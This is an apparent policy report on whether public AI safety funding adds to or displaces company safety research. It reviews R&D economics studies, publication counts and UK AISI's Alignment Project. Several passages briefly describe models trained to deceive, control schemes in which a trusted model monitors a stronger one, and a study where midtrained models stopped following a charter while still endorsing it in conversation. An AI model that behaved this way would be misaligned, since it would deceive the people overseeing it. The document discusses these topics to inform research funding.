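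Most studies in the review examine public money paid to companies, but UK AISI does much of its research itself and funds outside researchers. Only two examine how company research responds to publicly funded work at universities and other non-profit bodies. James Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories and found that public academic research led companies to spend more on learning about academic research, but not on learning from outside sources in general. Toole's own study covers drug companies in seven areas of medicine over fifteen years. When the stock of public basic research in an area grew by 1%, company R&D in that area grew by about 0.5%, but only after six to eight years.

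Companies may also react more strongly to cuts than to increases. In the early 1980s, Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer asked R&D executives at 25 firms how they responded to changes in federal funding for energy research. For each extra federal dollar, companies spent six more cents of their own money over two years. When the government withdrew a dollar, they cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and by another 19 cents in the third. These are the executives' own estimates, but they suggest that reversing a funding increase may not return company spending to its earlier level.

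Becker's review, *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, finds that earlier studies often showed subsidies crowding out private R&D, while newer ones typically show subsidies stimulating it. Better methods may explain part of the change, since recent researchers more often compare subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones and correct for how governments choose which firms to subsidise. One study of rich countries found that the effect of subsidies grows with their size up to a point, then shrinks and eventually becomes negative. University research and a larger supply of highly skilled people also usually raise private R&D.

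Becker also finds more agreement than before that tax credits work. Many newer estimates imply that if R&D becomes 10% cheaper for a firm, the firm does about 10% more of it in the long run, although results for individual countries range from under 2% to 18%. Some of this increase may be other spending that firms relabel as R&D to claim the credit. Relabelling would be even easier with a tax credit for AI safety, because safety work and product work overlap.

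### Defence budgets and medical grants

Changes in military spending can help isolate the effect of public R&D on private R&D, because they depend more on wars and foreign threats than on which industries have good research prospects. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) uses predicted changes in defence R&D to study industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual firms in France. In their 2019 working paper, privately funded R&D rises by 5% to 6% when government-funded R&D in the same industry or firm rises by 10%. They also find that government R&D in one country raises private R&D in the same industry abroad. If the same is true of AI safety, British public research could affect how much American developers spend on it.

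How much a 5% rise is worth per pound of public money depends on what the government and companies already spend. If a government spends £10 million on research in an industry and companies spend £100 million, an extra £1 million of public money brings in £5 million to £6 million from companies. If both spend £100 million, it takes an extra £10 million to bring in the same amount. Even if the percentage applied to AI safety, nobody outside the AI companies could convert it into pounds without published safety budgets.

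Firms also have a good reason to invest their own money in defence research when they expect an army to buy the result. Lichtenberg found in 1987 that the apparent effect of public R&D contracts on private R&D became insignificant once he counted each firm's sales to the government separately from its other sales. The defence instrument doesn't remove the effect of expected sales if military budgets for research and equipment rise together. Some of the crowding in that Moretti and colleagues measure may therefore come from those expected sales.

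Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to study patents by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012. They found that an extra $10 million in NIH grants for a research area led to 2.3 additional private patents, according to Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. More than half of the patents that resulted from NIH grants were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

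This result shows that public research made companies more inventive, but not that it made them spend more, because a company can get more patents from the same budget or even a smaller one. The equivalent in AI safety would be a developer whose models become safer without its safety team growing.

### Publications, people and inventions

Arora and colleagues follow 3,372 publicly traded US companies from 1986 to 2015. They separate three things that public research provides: knowledge published in journals, people with PhDs, and inventions. These are close to general knowledge, training and finished tools in AI safety.

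The study first estimates how much public research is relevant to each company. For knowledge, it counts publications from outside industry in the scientific fields where the company publishes. For people, it uses software to find PhD dissertations whose summaries resemble those of the company's patents. For inventions, it counts university patents in the kinds of technology the company patents.

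Their instrument is the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set federal agencies' budgets. Agencies tend to get more R&D money when Democrats hold more of the seats, and less when either party has a larger majority. Suppose one agency funds most research on materials and another funds most biology. If new members join the first agency's subcommittee and the agency's budget grows, public research relevant to a materials company will grow more than research relevant to a drug company. The seats probably didn't change because of a discovery about materials, so a difference in how the two companies respond is more likely to be an effect of the funding.

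Companies exposed to more university patents have slightly more patents of their own in a simple comparison, but fewer when the instrument is used. This suggests that promising technologies had been attracting both universities and companies. The table gives the estimated effect of increasing each kind of public research by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ. The scientists are those listed in a directory of accomplished North American researchers.

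| Increase in | Company patents | Company publications | Listed scientists employed | Company R&D spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% | −38% (uncertain) |
| People with relevant PhDs | +53% | +22% | +9% | +33% |
| Published knowledge | No clear effect | No clear effect | Very little effect | No clear effect |

These effects are smaller than they look. The first row shows the effect of adding one standard deviation, or 512 relevant university patents, which nearly triples the average company's 266. Arora and colleagues also calculate the percentages by extending the slope at the average in a straight line. Applying their logarithmic equation to the whole change gives a fall in company patents of about 25% instead of 51%, and an increase from more PhDs of about 38% instead of 53%. By the same equation, company patents fall by about 2.5% when university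 patents increase by a more ordinary 10%, and rise by about 3.4% when the number of PhDs increases by 10%.

University patents could reduce a company's research in two ways. The company might buy the patented invention instead of developing its own, or a start-up might use it to compete with the company. If companies mainly gained by buying inventions, university patents should make them more valuable. Arora and colleagues find that the companies' market value falls relative to their assets, so competition seems to matter more. A free safety tool such as UK AISI's testing software Inspect can save a developer some work, but it doesn't help a rival take the developer's customers. Free tools may therefore reduce companies' own research less than university patents do.

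The finding on published knowledge is the most surprising, and it counts against the expectation that general knowledge makes companies do more research. It may partly reflect how the researchers measured knowledge. They sorted all of natural science into 25 fields, which is too coarse to show whether a particular finding was useful to a particular company. They also looked for a response after one year, whereas Toole found that drug companies took six to eight years to respond. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the version published in *Management Science*, is more cautious. It reports little direct response at the time, on average, but stronger complementarity in the life sciences and among companies near the technological frontier.

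How companies respond to university inventions and the supply of PhDs also depends on whether they are near the frontier. Arora and colleagues count a company as at the frontier in a given year if it is in the top tenth for patents that combine technologies in new ways. A 1% increase in relevant university patents lowers patents at other companies by about 0.22%, but the effect at frontier companies is close to zero. Frontier companies still publish less when there are more university patents, but the drop is less than half as large as at other companies. A 1% increase in the supply of PhDs raises patents by 0.39% at frontier companies and 0.26% at others.

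Part of this contrast may come from how the frontier is defined, because a company with many new patents in a year is more likely to count as being at the frontier that year, and its patent total is also one of the results being compared. The same pattern appears in publications and hiring, so the definition is unlikely to explain all of it. A company's skill at making money from its patents made no consistent difference.

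### Who can use public science

A company at the frontier might respond differently because it has more absorptive capacity. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi test this idea more directly by looking at which companies are first to use a piece of public science in an invention. On average, companies gain little from using public science, especially in crowded fields, as one would expect, since their competitors can use it too. They gain more if they are the first to use it, partly because they can then secure broader patents. Companies that take part in scientific research are much more likely to be first.

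This fits the theory that a company has to do its own research to use other people's. It is weaker evidence that setting up a research team would have the same effect on any company, because companies with research teams may also have better managers or more money. There is also less to gain from being first with a safety method. The first developer to adopt a public method for detecting deception may have a safer model than its competitors for a few months, but it can't patent a method that somebody else has published.

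*The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025), however, finds that in the early days of corporate research, large American firms were especially likely to invest in fields where the country's universities lagged behind. These firms seem to have done research to make up for missing public science, rather than mainly to absorb what existed. If AI developers have the same motive, public research could reduce their own research by filling the gap.

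### What applies to AI safety

The effect of training people probably carries over best, since AI companies also need researchers and a researcher's skills outlast any one model. But training takes years, and Arora and colleagues allow six for a PhD. Until new researchers are trained, public hiring may mainly raise pay and add little research, as Goolsbee found. In David and colleagues' model of whole economies, public money is less likely to displace company research if the state employs a small share of researchers and the supply of researchers grows easily. AI safety is a small field, and UK AISI alone may well employ a noticeable share of its researchers.

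Higher pay might affect a frontier developer's total budget less than other companies' budgets. Salaries make up at least half of a typical R&D budget, according to the studies Becker cites, whereas Anthropic's largest cost is computing and infrastructure. This doesn't apply to the budget of a safety team that uses little computing power, because salaries make up a larger share of it.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so averages from thousands of firms are a poor guide to how they would respond. One chief executive's decision to close a safety team could outweigh any average response. The evidence suggests that public inventions would displace little of these companies' work, because they are at the frontier of AI. But a company can lead in building capable models and lag in safety research, in which case it might respond more like a follower. A university researcher who invents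 a safety tool also has few potential buyers, and so less chance of building a business around it. The competition that seems to drive the results for university patents is therefore probably weaker in AI safety.

Access is another difference. Any university with the right equipment can study a metal or a protein, but a developer decides who may examine the inner workings of its closed models. Outside researchers often have to use open-weight or older models, so their results may not hold for the company's own models. This makes public research a less complete replacement for company work and harder for the company to use, so it may do less to either reduce or increase that work.

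AI also changes faster than most of the industries in these studies. Arora and colleagues assume that the knowledge available to a company loses 15% of its value a year, so it takes more than four years to lose half. A set of tests for frontier models can become too easy within a year. If AI companies took six to eight years to respond, as the drug companies did, research on one particular model would by then be several generations out of date. Research on lasting problems, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims, has more time to influence what companies do.

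The largest difference between drug research and AI safety research is who benefits. A drug company that builds on an NIH discovery can patent the drug and sell it, which gives it a reason to spend its own money on development. Much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe goes to people who will never pay the developer anything. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) used data on 800,000 corporate publications and found that companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. The finding about rivals may not hold for safety research, since a developer also suffers if a rival has a serious accident.

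Public research on such risks is therefore less likely to attract company money than public research on drugs, unless regulation or the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to follow it up. It is also less likely to crowd out company research, because companies do less research on these risks to begin with. The evidence from other industries applies better to safety problems that customers will pay to avoid, such as a model that leaks a business's confidential data.

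## What companies and outside researchers publish

Counts of papers by AI companies and outside researchers can show, up to a point, whether the two groups study the same safety problems, which studies of drug makers and defence contractors can't. Publicly funded work may duplicate the companies' own if it covers questions their teams already study, or fill a gap if it covers questions they neglect.

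### An early map of company research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reviewed research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They searched the companies' websites by hand. They also used a program to search a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 categories, which they drew from existing research agendas and expert advice.

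Four categories account for 69 of the 80 papers. Thirty-one are on better ways of training models on human feedback, including methods in which AI systems help people judge answers they can't easily check. Nineteen are on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers. Ten are on robustness, meaning acceptable behaviour even on strange or hostile inputs, and nine are on testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies. No other category has more than three.

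Companies may fill a gap in this list without public money if they have a commercial reason to do so. Delaney and colleagues asked whether research in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback does well on all three. Even in this category, they expected companies to favour techniques that bring benefits quickly over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. They left out the values of founders and staff, which they thought might lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives suggest.

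They judged companies least likely to pursue three categories:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists study disease in mice. There was one company paper. Such work can alarm the public and invite regulation, and a company that has demonstrated a danger in its own laboratory may find it harder to deny negligence later.
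- **Multi-agent safety** concerns harm that arises when several AI systems interact. There were no company papers, and when something goes wrong between two companies' systems it may be unclear whom to blame, which weakens each company's reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design** means building systems whose safety follows from their construction, ideally with a mathematical proof. There were two company papers. It is a long-term bet that could mean abandoning the methods behind all current frontier models. A British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had already put £59 million into one version of it.

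Delaney and colleagues thought outsiders should work on safety tests no matter how much companies work on them, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass. So they didn't conclude that public money should avoid everything companies do.

### Where companies have moved since

Delaney and colleagues' prediction about model organisms has held up worst. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, lists the programmes through which company staff mentor outside researchers. Mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer model organisms as one of their topics. Mentoring is weaker evidence than publications, but companies would be unlikely to spend their researchers' time on a topic they wanted to avoid. Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might be an exception, because its researchers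 pioneered the method.

Companies have also started working on control, Redwood Research's field, which aims to keep even a hostile model from doing harm. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but they expected companies to start if outsiders showed it was promising. By 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was using a powerful model to review the conversations, reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. This resembles a scheme researchers at Redwood and elsewhere had tested, in which a weaker but trusted model screens code written by a stronger one.

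One would expect that sequence if outside knowledge led companies to do more safety work of their own. But OpenAI might have started monitoring its agents anyway once they could do more damage, and Redwood is not a public institute, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of public money in particular.

There is less sign of change in the other two categories, multi-agent safety and safety by design. The mentoring programmes in the index don't list either one. Google DeepMind studied interactions between AI systems well before 2024, but Delaney and colleagues missed some of this work because the papers' titles didn't contain their search terms.

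### Whether outsiders study the same topics

A 2026 count allows a rough comparison. Its compilers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts, and identified 2,328 as safety papers. Some come from companies, but roughly three-quarters of the safety papers the compilers could check had no identifiable link to any of the specialist safety organisations, AI companies and funders they searched for. This suggests that most of the safety papers probably come from outside the frontier developers.

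The table sets these papers beside Delaney and colleagues' 80. The categories match only approximately, and the conference papers cover a longer period.

| Topic | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback, and oversight of it | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness and attacks on models | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
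| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Companies and outside researchers publish mostly on the same few topics, so they could easily duplicate each other's work. Interpretability makes up about a quarter of what each group publishes. The groups differ most clearly in tests for dangerous abilities, where companies have an advantage because they can test models that nobody else has.

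The bottom rows suggest that universities won't necessarily take up a topic that companies neglect. Model organisms and control are nearly absent from the conferences too. Researchers may be publishing this work as preprints and blog posts, which the conference count leaves out. Still, a funder who expected academics to fill the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified would have found little sign of it in the conference programmes.

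Outside research has also grown much faster than company research. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of those accepted at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The three-conference count gives similar shares, and its yearly total rose from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 744 in 2025. The Future of Life Institute counts company papers that could plausibly help to avert large-scale risks:

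| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The other four companies in the index (xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) have none. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together went from 22 papers in 2023 to 38 in 2025, while the conference total grew more than sevenfold.

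Google DeepMind's count fell just as Britain was building up its public institute, which could suggest crowding out. But Anthropic's count nearly tripled over the same two years, and in early 2026 Google DeepMind's was on course to pass its 2023 level. The counts are also small, and the list they come from had two compilers, one researcher up to July 2025 and the institute after that.

### Before and after release

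*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities with strong AI research. A keyword search followed by a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. The study's definition of safety and reliability is much broader than Delaney and colleagues' and includes bias, privacy and policy. Comparing the two groups by topic can miss risks that neither group studies.

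Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues split the credit among the institutions in proportion to their authors. A university with two of a paper's ten authors gets a fifth of the paper and a fifth of its citations. Counted this way, papers on safety and reliability make up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

The companies' safety papers are concentrated in alignment and testing, most of which concerns models before release. Universities publish far more on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to high-risk uses and to problems that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers contained any of these terms.

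The gap between universities and companies varies by risk. Universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). The two published nearly the same number on hallucinations and other factual errors (28 against 24). That would make sense if companies mostly study the failures their customers complain about. The search is crude, though, because it counts a paper only if its title or abstract contains one of the chosen words. It could miss a study of lonely teenagers who become attached to chatbots.

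Strauss and colleagues blame the companies' neglect of these risks on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts rare catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. A reader who shares that philosophy will see less of a gap. But incentives can't be the whole explanation, because the universities have no product to protect and their share is only slightly higher. Strauss and colleagues also point to limited access to data, which better explains the universities' share. The companies hold the records of what users ask, what models answer and what goes wrong, and outsiders see very little of this. Extra grants for research on deployed systems may therefore achieve little unless companies also have to share data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers limited access, with legal protection for the companies that provide it.

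Silva finds a similar division within conference research. Only 11% of safety papers mention direct harms to society, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, and 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements. Whether outsiders are filling the gap left by companies therefore depends partly on whether ethics research counts as safety research. A government that funds the two separately could end up with a safety programme much like a company's.

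### Who builds on whose work

Company papers are cited far more often than university papers. In Strauss and colleagues' data, company papers on generative AI average 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have many more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. After adjusting for topic, company papers still had about four and a half times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

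Selection explains some of this, since a company that publishes only its most important results will have a high average. Papers also attract citations through famous models and well-read websites, as well as through good ideas. Even so, the totals suggest that a lot of general knowledge passes from companies to outside researchers. A publicly funded researcher who extends a method from Anthropic relies on Anthropic's safety team, and would have less to work with if that team shrank.

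Citation totals don't show who is citing whom. Finding out whether companies and publicly funded researchers use each other's safety work would require tracing the references in company safety papers to the grants that funded the cited work, and identifying the company research cited in publicly funded papers. Nobody appears to have published such data.

The closest study covers AI research in general. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers slightly more often than the other groups' citation patterns would suggest, and they cited unfunded papers less often.

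If company safety researchers behave the same way, publicly funded papers reach them a little less easily than papers from other companies. But the data stop in 2022, when only about 1% of papers at the three large machine-learning conferences were about safety. Gnewuch and Ruas also group public and non-profit funders together, which is a serious problem in a field where philanthropy pays for so much. Their "industry-funded" category includes university papers with a company grant, but it can miss papers by a company's own staff, who have no particular reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder.

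Better data would still leave out some uses of public research. An engineer can install a public testing tool without writing a paper, and a company can read a public result, decide it is wrong, and save six months of work.

### What companies keep back

All these counts depend on what companies choose to publish. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might keep safety research to itself. The research may also make models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Publishing could help attackers learn how the company's defences work, and sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

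Secrecy affects some topics more than others, which makes it a worse problem than if companies published half of their work on every topic. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research is safer kept private. Suppose a company finishes 20 projects on each topic and publishes 18 on interpretability and 6 on robustness. An outside funder would see three times as much interpretability as robustness, conclude that companies were neglecting robustness, and perhaps pay to repeat some of the 14 unpublished robustness projects. The larger share of robustness work at conferences might partly reflect such secrecy.

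Companies also publish safety work that the counts exclude. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it, and the Future of Life Institute leaves out similar documents. The counts therefore omit much routine testing before release, which is where a government institute is most likely to repeat a company's work.

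Publication habits also change over time. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, and note its shift from pure research towards products. If a company keeps its full safety team but stops publishing, its paper count falls just as it would if public research had crowded the team out.

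Safety's share of a company's publications is also an unreliable measure of how much of its research is on safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, even though the number of safety papers Anthropic published was increasing. One reader pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another objected that companies publish very little of their work on making frontier models more capable. If so, safety probably makes up a much larger share of their published research than of all their research.

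### Why a division of labour proves little

It is often unclear whether a paper is company work or outside work, and some papers are both, such as one by a student on a state grant with a mentor at Anthropic. In the three-conference count, Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 safety papers but led 42 of them. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between their companies and universities, but they looked at only six universities, and much of the collaboration may happen through mentoring programmes and smaller organisations.

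Funding is even harder to trace. Authors don't always list their funders, and a salaried government scientist may have no grant to mention. The three-conference count found 120 safety papers that credited Open Philanthropy, but it searched for specialist safety funders, so it can't show how many papers general science agencies paid for. Some grants also mix public and private money. OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to an alignment research fund that UK AISI set up.

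If better records showed that companies study one set of topics and publicly funded researchers another, there could be several explanations. Companies might have left some topics alone because public researchers had them covered, which would be crowding out. Funders might instead have chosen topics that companies were already ignoring, as Delaney and colleagues' analysis would encourage them to do. In that case, the companies' choices shaped public funding, which might have had no effect on the companies. Or each side might be doing what its data, computing power and incentives make easiest.

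Overlap is just as hard to interpret. Two interpretability teams may be repeating each other's experiments, or one may be using an open model to test whether the other's method works at all. The label "interpretability" is too broad to distinguish these cases.

A better test would need an instrument that shifts public funding for a single safety topic, as congressional subcommittee seats did for US research in general. Even then, the small number of company papers would make the test difficult. The three leading companies published 38 relevant papers in 2025, an average of between three and four for each of Delaney and colleagues' 11 categories. With so few papers, it would be hard to tell whether a company had dropped a topic because of public research or its team had a slow year.

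## Public grants for basic alignment research

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Public money seems least likely to replace company work in the most basic part of this research, which deals with theories more than with particular models. The results are general knowledge, no company can keep all the benefits, and a mathematician can often do the work without a frontier model. UK AISI's grant programme for such research, the Alignment Project, is a good place to check this because UK AISI has published a fair amount about what it funds.

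### The Alignment Project

UK AISI opened the programme on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. The UK government's call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, covered two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million to universities, nonprofits and companies, and invited applications from people who had never worked on alignment.

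By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The average grant is therefore about £450,000. The projects come from mathematics, learning theory (the study of what a system can learn from a given amount of data), economics, cognitive science and other fields.

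Only part of this money is public. The backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. UK AISI's announcement gives a figure for only one backer, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Governments therefore contributed at most about £21 million, and probably less.

Grant-holders also get help beyond funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would supply computing resources. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a research sponsor for several weeks to improve the proposal, and grant-holders can discuss their work with a member of UK AISI's alignment team. This guidance probably matters most to newcomers, since an economist with no background in alignment could easily spend a year solving a problem that doesn't arise in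 real systems.

UK AISI judged the applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team. These criteria don't include whether a company would have done the work anyway. UK AISI's *Grants* sets a similar requirement for the smaller Challenge Fund, calling for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". But applicants can't say much about what companies are planning in private, so this requirement mostly tests whether they have another source of money.

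UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also suggests that applicants look for ideas in lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. A project from such a list is more likely to be useful to a company, because the company's own researchers have said they want the answer. For the same reason, it is also more likely to be work the company would eventually have done itself.

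The programme's future is unclear. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. By August applications were closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

### From a grant to a company's model

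The funded projects differ a lot in how much work a company would have to do before using them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism and information design, the branches of economics that study how rules and information shape what people do. One of their topics is memory, which a designer can erase in an AI system but not in an employee. A company might delete a model's memory of past inspections so that the model can't learn to recognise the next one.

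Bergemann and Morris aim to provide a framework for thinking about such choices. A company that wanted to use it would need someone who could follow the economics. That person would have to check whether the company's model responds to incentives at all like the idealised agents in the theory, then work out what to delete and whether customers would miss it. The company would have to do most of the work of applying the research, and a company without a safety team would probably get nothing from it.

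Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but a model could fit its training data in many ways, and it is hard to predict which one the optimiser will find. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards a complicated aligned solution instead of a simpler misaligned one. The project will test the method at a larger scale, along with a change to the part of the model that relates words to one another.

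A company would have to compare the new optimiser with its own on small models, and then on progressively larger ones, before risking an expensive training run on it. It would have a commercial reason to do this if the method also made training faster, but then the public grant would also be helping it build more capable models. The research began before the grant. A closely related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026), came out the month before UK AISI announced its awards, and it credits Simons programmes with funding Silverstein's part. In this case, public money seems to be paying for larger tests of an existing idea.

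LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is attempting a more radical design called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning as little tendency to pursue its own aims. A separate system tracks the source of each piece of web data and how far to trust it. To adopt all of this, a company would have to change how it prepares data and trains models. It might be easier to run Scientist AI alongside the company's existing model to check what that model does.

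This is close to safety by design, one of the categories that Delaney and colleagues thought companies were least likely to pursue. Public money for it is therefore unlikely to duplicate company work, but companies would find the results hard to use. John Duchi leads a project on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E, the department of two of his colleagues on the project. Training on human feedback was the largest category of company papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, so a company could probably use Duchi's results quickly but might well have found some of them itself. Funders may find little research that companies wouldn't do themselves but would readily use.

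### An early result

In September 2026, Baines, Bostock and colleagues published *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, one of the first results funded by the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving was the other funder. The paper studies a technique that developers use between the two main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns from a vast amount of general text, and in the last it learns from examples of the behaviour its developer wants. Alignment midtraining adds documents in between that describe the rules or motives the model should have. Developers hope the model will then behave well in situations that the later examples don't cover.

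The main experiment uses an invented world in which the model chooses one of five ships for a trading run. During midtraining, some models read documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and others read about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven clauses. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same ship. Midtraining had worked as hoped up to this point, since in test cases where the motives conflict, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models took the profitable ship 92% of the time.

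The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had been trained on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) about the charter. The profit model's figure fell to 46%. When the researchers asked the altered charter model about the charter, it still explained and endorsed it about as readily as before, so a developer that checked its model by talking to it would have missed the change.

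In another test, the documents covered all seven of the charter's clauses, but the later examples showed only five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two clauses without giving examples of them being followed, which is a problem for a technique meant to cover situations that nobody can demonstrate. Midtraining also had much less effect when the last stage of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter but still chose the profitable ship.

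Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when the later examples are complete but doesn't make up for gaps or mistakes in them. They also expect their methods don't accurately match what frontier companies do, because the companies publish too little about it. A company would have to repeat the experiment in its own training process, for example by adding a few contrary examples and seeing whether the model's motives change. It could copy the design for free but would need its own staff and computing power.

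This is what one would expect if publicly funded research complements the work of company safety teams. The research is most useful to a company that already has people working on midtraining, and it gives them more to do. A company might instead decide that midtraining isn't worth the trouble and drop it, and it is too early to know how any company has responded. The study also shows that outsiders don't only do theory. It studied a training technique using open models of up to 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is the kind of work companies might be expected to do best.

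### OpenAI's division of labour

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. OpenAI thinks companies like itself are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and it puts much of its own effort into methods that can keep up as models improve. It says "labs do not retain a comparative advantage" in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants outsiders to work on theory and unusual ideas, partly because today's methods may stop working as AI advances. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the grant "complements our internal alignment work".

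This is the most direct statement by a frontier developer that publicly run research adds to its own. But comparative advantage doesn't imply that public research will lead a company to do more of everything. In economics, having a comparative advantage in something means giving up less other work to do it than others would, and a company can lack that advantage even in a field where its staff are better than anyone else.

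Suppose a company researcher can complete either four experiments on frontier models or two theoretical results in a year, and an outsider without access to those models can complete one experiment or one theoretical result. The company researcher is better at both, but gives up two experiments for each theoretical result, while the outsider gives up only one. If the company has two theorists and a government pays four outsiders to produce the same four results, the company can move its theorists to experiments and complete eight more experiments a year without any loss of theory. Its total safety effort is unchanged, though it no longer works on theory.

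If OpenAI is right about comparative advantage, public grants could complement its safety team as a whole while replacing any theoretical work the team would have done. That would be good as long as the theorists kept working on safety. OpenAI didn't promise this when it explained the grant, and its explanation is also consistent with never having planned to do the theoretical work.

There are other reasons not to rely on it too heavily. A company that gives money to a government programme is unlikely to describe the programme as a replacement for its own work. UK AISI also tests OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has something to gain from good relations with it. The sum is also small for a frontier developer. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026, $7.5 million would last about two hours. OpenAI could have given this much to help its reputation, without expecting to use any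 of the research.

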